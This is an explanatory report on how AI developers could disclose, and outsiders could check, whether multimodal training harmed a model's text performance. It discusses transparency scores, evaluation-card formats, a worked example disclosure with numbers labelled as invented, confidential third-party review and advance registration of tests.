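The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Companies often use these reports to disclose new information, which in 2024 covered an average of 16.6 indicators per company. So when a company stops submitting reports, its score can fall even if it withdraws nothing it had already published.

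Seven of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 lost points, with drops of 14 for OpenAI, 6 for Google and 5 for Anthropic. Because the criteria changed between the two years, a change of five or six points is weak evidence that a company became more secretive. But some of the decline is real. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computation and energy it used for training, and in 2025 it did not.

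### What a complete evaluation report would contain

Model cards began in 2019 as a proposed standard format for describing a model and its test results. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues argue in *EvalCards* (2025) that the original format suits today's general-purpose models poorly, partly because it doesn't specify how to link each claimed ability to a test, a prompt and a scoring rule.

The EvalCard is a proposed format for a short summary of test results, based on a review of 68 papers. For each ability, the developer reports the benchmark, the score, the scoring rule and how it prompted the model. It also states which media it tested. If a model accepts both text and images, readers can then see whether a result involved both or text alone.

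This would make it harder to mistake a gap in scores between input types for an effect of multimodal training on text performance. But the EvalCard describes one model, so it wouldn't show what a text-only counterpart would have scored on the same questions.

The researchers tried the format on existing models and found that basic details were often missing. Their card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small text model from Alibaba, lists 11 tests of ability but gives the scoring rule as "N.A" for six.

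*Evaluation Cards*, a separate project despite the similar name, also records what published results leave out. Its database covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, 96.5% lacked at least one detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format or the temperature. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outside reports included 16.6% of these details and the developers' reports included none.

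Almost all the results in the database were reported by a single party. When more than one organisation had reported a result, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The effect of multimodal training on text performance is usually smaller than that threshold, so comparing a multimodal model's score from one source with a text model's score from another could easily give the wrong answer.

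These percentages come from a community collection that depends on what its 30 contributing organisations chose to add, so it is not a representative sample of developers' reports. The software may also have missed details in long technical reports, so the figure of zero for developers may be too low. Most of the almost 6,000 models in the collection are probably open-weight, so the averages may not apply to the few dozen closed models that most people use.

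If a developer published scores for a text-only counterpart, a complete set of records would still help readers check whether the developer had tested both models with the same prompts and settings. The project's framework includes baselines among the things evaluators should consider before running a test, but evaluators don't have to fill in every field.

### The case against requiring more

Some advocates of better reporting also warn against asking for too much. Dhar and colleagues write that reports should be easy to produce and should not require evaluations that use excessive computation. Training a full-size text-only counterpart solely for a report would be an extreme example of such computation. *Evaluation Cards* adds that developers have rarely adopted forms they must fill in by hand, partly because the forms repeat work already done for model and system cards.

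A second objection is that details of training would help competitors. The Commission accepted this when it designed the public summary. The objection is strong for an exact data mixture, which a rival could copy, but weaker for a pair of test scores, which would show that a training method had worked without explaining how.

A third view is that governments should require disclosure only for serious risks. The California and New York laws mostly follow this approach. It makes sense for the effect of multimodal training on text performance, since a small loss in maths or programming rarely endangers anyone and regulators with limited staff have more urgent things to check.

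But disclosure limited to risk doesn't help researchers who want to know which training methods work, or anyone trying to understand why scores are rising. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve transparency on many of the topics they measure, and suggest that governments consider intervening. They also treat the costs of transparency as an open question.

These objections are strong reasons not to force developers to train a text-only counterpart. They are much weaker when a developer has already made the comparison for its own use and advertises that its model's text ability is intact. Publishing the scores would then take almost no computation, and the main remaining objection would be commercial secrecy.

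## How could outsiders check a claim that text ability was preserved?

Outsiders can test how well a closed model handles text, but only its developer can provide direct evidence of how the model would have done without multimodal training. Some of that evidence would take almost no effort to publish. Training small comparison models would take more work, but probably only a few percent of the computation used to train the main model. A developer that wants to keep the details secret could share them privately with an outside reviewer.

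### What public access allows

Anyone with access to a closed model can repeat its text tests. This can reveal when a score depends on an unusual setup, as with the 10-point gap between Anthropic's and Epoch AI's results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But calculating the effect of multimodal training on text performance also requires the score of a comparable model trained only on text.

Outsiders can also roughly estimate how multimodal training affected text ability by comparing two models from the same developer, if only one had that training and they are otherwise similar. Some of Alibaba's downloadable models meet these conditions. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually compare new models with others that also learned from images, so repeating those comparisons would miss any loss that both models share.

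Comparing typed and spoken versions of the same task is less useful than it looks. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* gives models 354 conversations in each of ten languages, once as transcripts of the user's words and once as audio. Another model checks the final reply against a list of requirements, such as remembering an earlier fact or following the user's latest correction. Three of the models met these shares of the requirements:

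| Model | From transcripts | From speech | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Omni (Alibaba) | 85.7% | 85.1% | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 86.1% | 81.3% | −4.8 |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 86.0% | 62.6% | −23.4 |

The transcript scores are almost identical, but the gaps range from less than one point to more than 23. Outsiders can therefore infer very little from a model's gap about how good it is with text, let alone how good it would have been without multimodal training. Measuring the effect of that training on text performance requires comparing two models, but this gap, like the gap between typed questions and images of them, is a difference between one model's scores on two kinds of input.

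The researchers also had each model transcribe the audio and then answer from its own transcripts. Muse-Spark then met every requirement in 58.6% of conversations, up from 32.4% and close to the 64.0% it achieved with the reference transcripts. Most of its loss therefore came from working directly with speech. Meta could presumably fix much of that without changing how the model responds to typed questions.

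Testing a single released model can't show how its text-only counterpart would score. Multimodal training has already changed the model's weights, and the same answers could have come from training that lowered its text score by three points or raised it by three. Leaving images out of the prompt doesn't undo that training. Downloading the weights doesn't help either, unless the developer also releases the backbone or a similar text model.

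Outsiders can train their own small models to check such a claim, but they need to know the training recipe. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model designs and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025 to see which had improved more. They estimate that, at the largest scale they tested, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. They could do this because the designs and the data were public. The same approach with images would measure the effect of a public data mixture, which might be quite different from the one used to train GPT-6 Astra.

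### Disclosures from cheapest to dearest

A developer could publish any of the following, although the main AI laws do not require it to:

| Disclosure | What it would establish | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline's name and the media it learned from | What the developer means by a phrase like "text-only counterpart" | A clearly described baseline can still be a poor one |
| Every text test the developer ran | Whether the published scores are a selection | The list may contain few tests of vulnerable skills, or leave out tests of discarded versions |
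| Text scores before and after each training stage | When text ability rose or fell | A stage may change the text data and learning rate as well as adding images |
| Text loss, separate from loss on other media | Whether the model became worse at predicting text | Loss can recover when test scores do not, and it usually leaves out post-training |
| Small text-only and multimodal models at several sizes | The text effect of the developer's mixture in small models | The effect may differ in a much larger model |
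| A full-size text-only counterpart | The text effect in the released model | One run on each side leaves room for chance, and the developer may have tuned only the multimodal model carefully |

The first four require no new training. Developers normally save copies of a model as they train it, so they can run the tests on those copies to get scores for each stage. These scores are most informative in late fusion, where one copy dates from just before image training began, but early fusion has no such copy. Readers would also need to know the learning-rate schedule, because a copy from before the cooldown can score poorly for reasons unrelated to images, as the Apertus team found.

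Even a comparison with a full-size text-only model can be unfair. A developer might spend months adjusting settings to suit the multimodal model, then reuse them for a text-only model that would have done better with different ones. This would make multimodal training look more beneficial than it was.

The developer also has to define "preserved", preferably by stating in advance the largest loss that would still count as preservation, then showing that the uncertainty range excludes any larger loss. Finding no statistically significant difference isn't enough, because a short test will usually miss a loss of a point or two. If the limit is one point, a measured effect of −0.4 ± 0.5 supports the claim, but −0.4 ± 2 doesn't, because the loss could be as large as 2.4 points.

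### A specimen disclosure

Suppose a developer releases a multimodal model with 256 billion parameters, trained by early fusion. The developer has also trained pairs of smaller models, one multimodal and one text-only, at 1, 4 and 16 billion parameters, and repeated each pair three times from different random starting weights. The numbers below are invented, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

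| Item | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Claim | Multimodal training lowers the average text score by less than 1 point |
| Baseline | Text-only models trained on the same text for this comparison |
| Tests | 20 tests in four equal groups, chosen before training and all reported |
| Average effect by size | 1B: −1.1 ± 0.8; 4B: −0.8 ± 0.8; 16B: −0.5 ± 0.8 |
| Average effect over all sizes | −0.8 ± 0.5 |
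| Effect by skill | Knowledge −0.3 ± 0.5; contest maths −2.4 ± 1.3; programming −1.1 ± 0.9; long documents +0.6 ± 1.0 |
| Effect at the same total computation | −1.5 ± 0.5 |
| Text loss at 16B | 0.007 ± 0.003 nats higher than in the text-only model |
| Released model's average text score | 64.2 ± 0.4 after main pretraining, 68.0 ± 0.4 after the cooldown, 79.5 ± 0.4 after post-training |
| Full-size counterpart | None |

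These results do not support the developer's claim, even for the small models. The range for the average effect is −1.3 to −0.3, so the true loss could be more than one point. A fair summary would be that multimodal training lowered the small models' scores by a little under a point on average, with most of the loss in contest maths, and that the developer doesn't know whether the full-size model lost anything.

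The released model's text scores rose at every stage, but this is weak evidence that multimodal training preserved its text ability, because a text-only model would have improved too.

### How much would the small models cost?

Developers can reasonably object to the cost of extra training. In *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, Alibaba cites "prohibitive experimental cost" as the reason it did not repeat its comparison across all model sizes. But in the same passage, Alibaba bases its conclusions partly on "internal experiments" that it doesn't describe. It had already paid for those experiments, and publishing the results would have cost little.

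New experiments need not be expensive if the models are small. By the approximation that *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* uses, computation is proportional to parameters times tokens. If larger models also get proportionally more tokens, it therefore grows with the square of the number of parameters. Training one model at each of the three small sizes in the specimen would then take

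(1² + 4² + 16²) / 256² = 273 / 65,536 = 0.4%

of the computation for the 256-billion-parameter model. The developer needs two models at each size and three repeats, which brings the total to 2.5%. Adding a single pair with 64 billion parameters would take another 12.5%, and a full-size counterpart would take about 100%. Testing and staff time would cost extra. So the objection is strong against a full-size counterpart, but much weaker against a few small models, especially if the developer already trains such models to choose its data mixture.

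### When do small models predict large ones?

The forecast for the large model in the specimen depends heavily on whether one assumes that the effect of multimodal training changes with model size. If the effect is the same at every size, the best estimate for 256 billion parameters is the overall average, −0.8 ± 0.5. But the loss in the small models shrank by 0.3 points with each fourfold increase in size. If that trend continued for two more steps, to 64 and then 256 billion, the effect would be +0.1.

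The second estimate is also much less certain. When three equally spaced points determine a straight line, the standard error of a forecast two steps beyond the last one is

*σ* · √(1/3 + 3²/2) ≈ 2.2*σ*

where *σ* is the standard error at each size. In the specimen *σ* is 0.4 points, so the forecast is +0.1 ± 1.7. Three small pairs can therefore be enough to detect a loss in small models and still say very little about a model 16 times larger than the biggest of them. Adding results at 64 billion parameters, with the same precision, would narrow the range to about ± 1.0.

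Some evidence suggests that effects change with scale. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* describes research on new algorithms from 2012 to 2023, whose efficiency gains grew with the amount of computation. If methods of combining text with images behave similarly, experiments on small models could give a wrong estimate of their effect in a large one. The findings on multimodal training itself conflict. Liew and colleagues found that the harm to text barely depended on model size, while the larger Apertus model seemed to lose less text ability than the smaller one.

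A developer could test its own forecast before relying on it. It would fit a trend to the three smallest sizes, write down a prediction for 64 billion parameters and then train the pair of models at that size. A correct prediction would make the forecast for models four times larger more believable, though not certain. The small models should also go through post-training. In Alibaba's work on Qwen3-Omni, the base models in the controlled comparison showed no clear loss, but the finished models scored more than three points below their text-only counterparts on average.

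### What OpenAI's loss record let outsiders check

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published text-loss figures for the company's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed that developers use this measure in shared safety standards. According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

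Two days later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The paper fitted two straight lines to the data, which cover 13 models tested on one fixed set of text from OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

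OpenAI had published the individual figures, so outsiders could calculate the trend themselves and argue about its cause. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues that public information largely explains the jump. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then released a model that one of its leaders described as the product of two years of research. On this account, much of the sudden improvement was ordinary progress that appeared all at once, though the loss figures aren't enough to determine whether that is right.

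Outsiders also couldn't repeat the measurements because the test text came from a private codebase. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports a concern that the shape of the curve might be a measurement artefact. It doubts that explanation but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

OpenAI may also not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a file is 900 nats. If the file contains 1,000 tokens, the loss is 0.90 per token. If a new tokenizer divides the same file into 900 longer tokens, the loss becomes 1.00 per token, although the model predicts the file equally well. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, which also learned from images and sound. Without a correction, a change in loss between GPT-4o and earlier models could come from the tokenizer, the multimodal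 training or something else. Reporting loss per character would correct for the difference in token counts.

The blog also reports that loss hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Training on images and sound could explain the slow progress, but OpenAI's difficulties with scaling could explain it equally well. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have to publish the loss of a text-only model measured on the same text.

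A text penalty of 0.01 would equal more than five months of improvement at the earlier rate of progress, but about three weeks at the later rate. The same penalty could therefore have been a serious setback in 2024 and a minor one in 2026.

Loss still doesn't measure the effects of post-training. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight reasoning models with the same base-model loss also became more capable over time, at about half the speed of the best open-weight models overall. Equal text loss would therefore be good evidence that multimodal pretraining did not harm text prediction, but weak evidence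 that the finished model kept all its text skills.

### Can a developer keep its recipe secret?

Pachocki acknowledges that the loss figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but OpenAI decided that shared safety measures justified publishing them. Anthropic's chief science officer responded 12 days later with the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Companies will therefore sometimes disclose commercially sensitive figures, and one company's disclosure can encourage another. But both companies were discussing how to control very powerful AI, and it is harder to imagine either revealing as much over a two-point difference in contest maths.

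A developer could reveal less by publishing only the difference from a baseline. For example, it could report that multimodal training lowered its model's average text score by 0.8 points without giving the scores, the data mixture or the size of the models. This would be of little help to a rival trying to copy the training recipe.

The difference in accuracy alone can be hard to interpret. A fall from 95% to 94% increases the number of wrong answers by a fifth, while a fall from 50% to 49% increases it by only 2%. The developer could solve this by also reporting the relative change in errors. Readers would still have to trust that the baseline was fair, unless someone independent had examined it.

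### What a confidential review can add

METR's work at Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), shows how such an examination might go. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computation, staffing and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models.

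The reviewers tried to measure how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before. Their main estimate was that test scores were rising 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The terms described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and say whether a finding depended on it. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

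The review also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a confidential version of the report, the company called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. A reviewer with similar access could check whether a phrase like "on par with text-only models" fairly describes a developer's internal results.

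Readers who hadn't seen the redacted evidence could check much less. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's published chart with different trend lines and found that a one-time jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fitted the data quite well. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with later additions) used public scores to question the cause of the speed-up. OpenAI's models had shown a similar speed-up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, so Anthropic's might be the same change happening later, with little contribution from AI doing research. METR may have seen evidence against that explanation that outsiders can't check.

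A review of how multimodal training affected text would be much simpler, because it would compare the text scores of two models, the multimodal model and a text-only counterpart. The reviewer would need the training settings and records for both, to confirm that they differed only as the developer said. The developer could let the reviewer send test questions to both models without handing over the weights. The reviewer could then publish the difference in scores, its uncertainty and a description of anything the developer had redacted. This only works if the developer has trained a counterpart, at full size or smaller. If it hasn't, the reviewer can at least confirm that no counterpart exists.

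Even a short written questionnaire would help. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its test results for GPT-5 were not misleading. A similar checklist could ask whether the developer had trained any comparable model without images, and whether it had run text tests that it left out of its announcement. A truthful "no" to both questions would rule out the most suspicious explanation for silence, that the developer had found a loss in text performance and withheld it. If the developer answered "yes", readers would know that a result exists, even if the number stayed private.

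### Registering tests in advance

Before training, a developer could also register its tests, the settings, the baseline and the largest loss that would count as preservation. Readers could then compare the published results with the plan, which would make selective reporting easier to detect.

Medicine has long registered trial plans in advance, with mixed success. Registration didn't prevent undeclared changes in clinical trials, but it allowed Goldacre and colleagues to find them. The journals then published fewer than half of the team's correction letters. An AI registry would therefore need somebody to compare results with plans, and somewhere outside the developer's control to publish any discrepancies.

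Registration is harder to time in AI than in medicine. A medical trial has no results when researchers register it, but an AI developer can test a model every few days during training. A developer that registers its tests halfway through can choose the ones on which the model is already doing well. It should therefore register them before the main training run and clearly mark any it adds later.

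The list may be commercially sensitive, since it could reveal something about what the developer is building. The developer could keep it private until release by first publishing only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the list's text. Changing even one word would produce a different code, so readers could later confirm that the released list was the original. A dishonest developer might register several lists and reveal only the most flattering, so a public log would have to show how many it had registered for each model.

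An outside evaluator could choose some of the tests and keep the questions secret until the model is finished. The developer then could not drop a test because of a bad result or train the model on its questions. The evaluator would still need access to a comparable text-only model to measure how multimodal training affected text performance.
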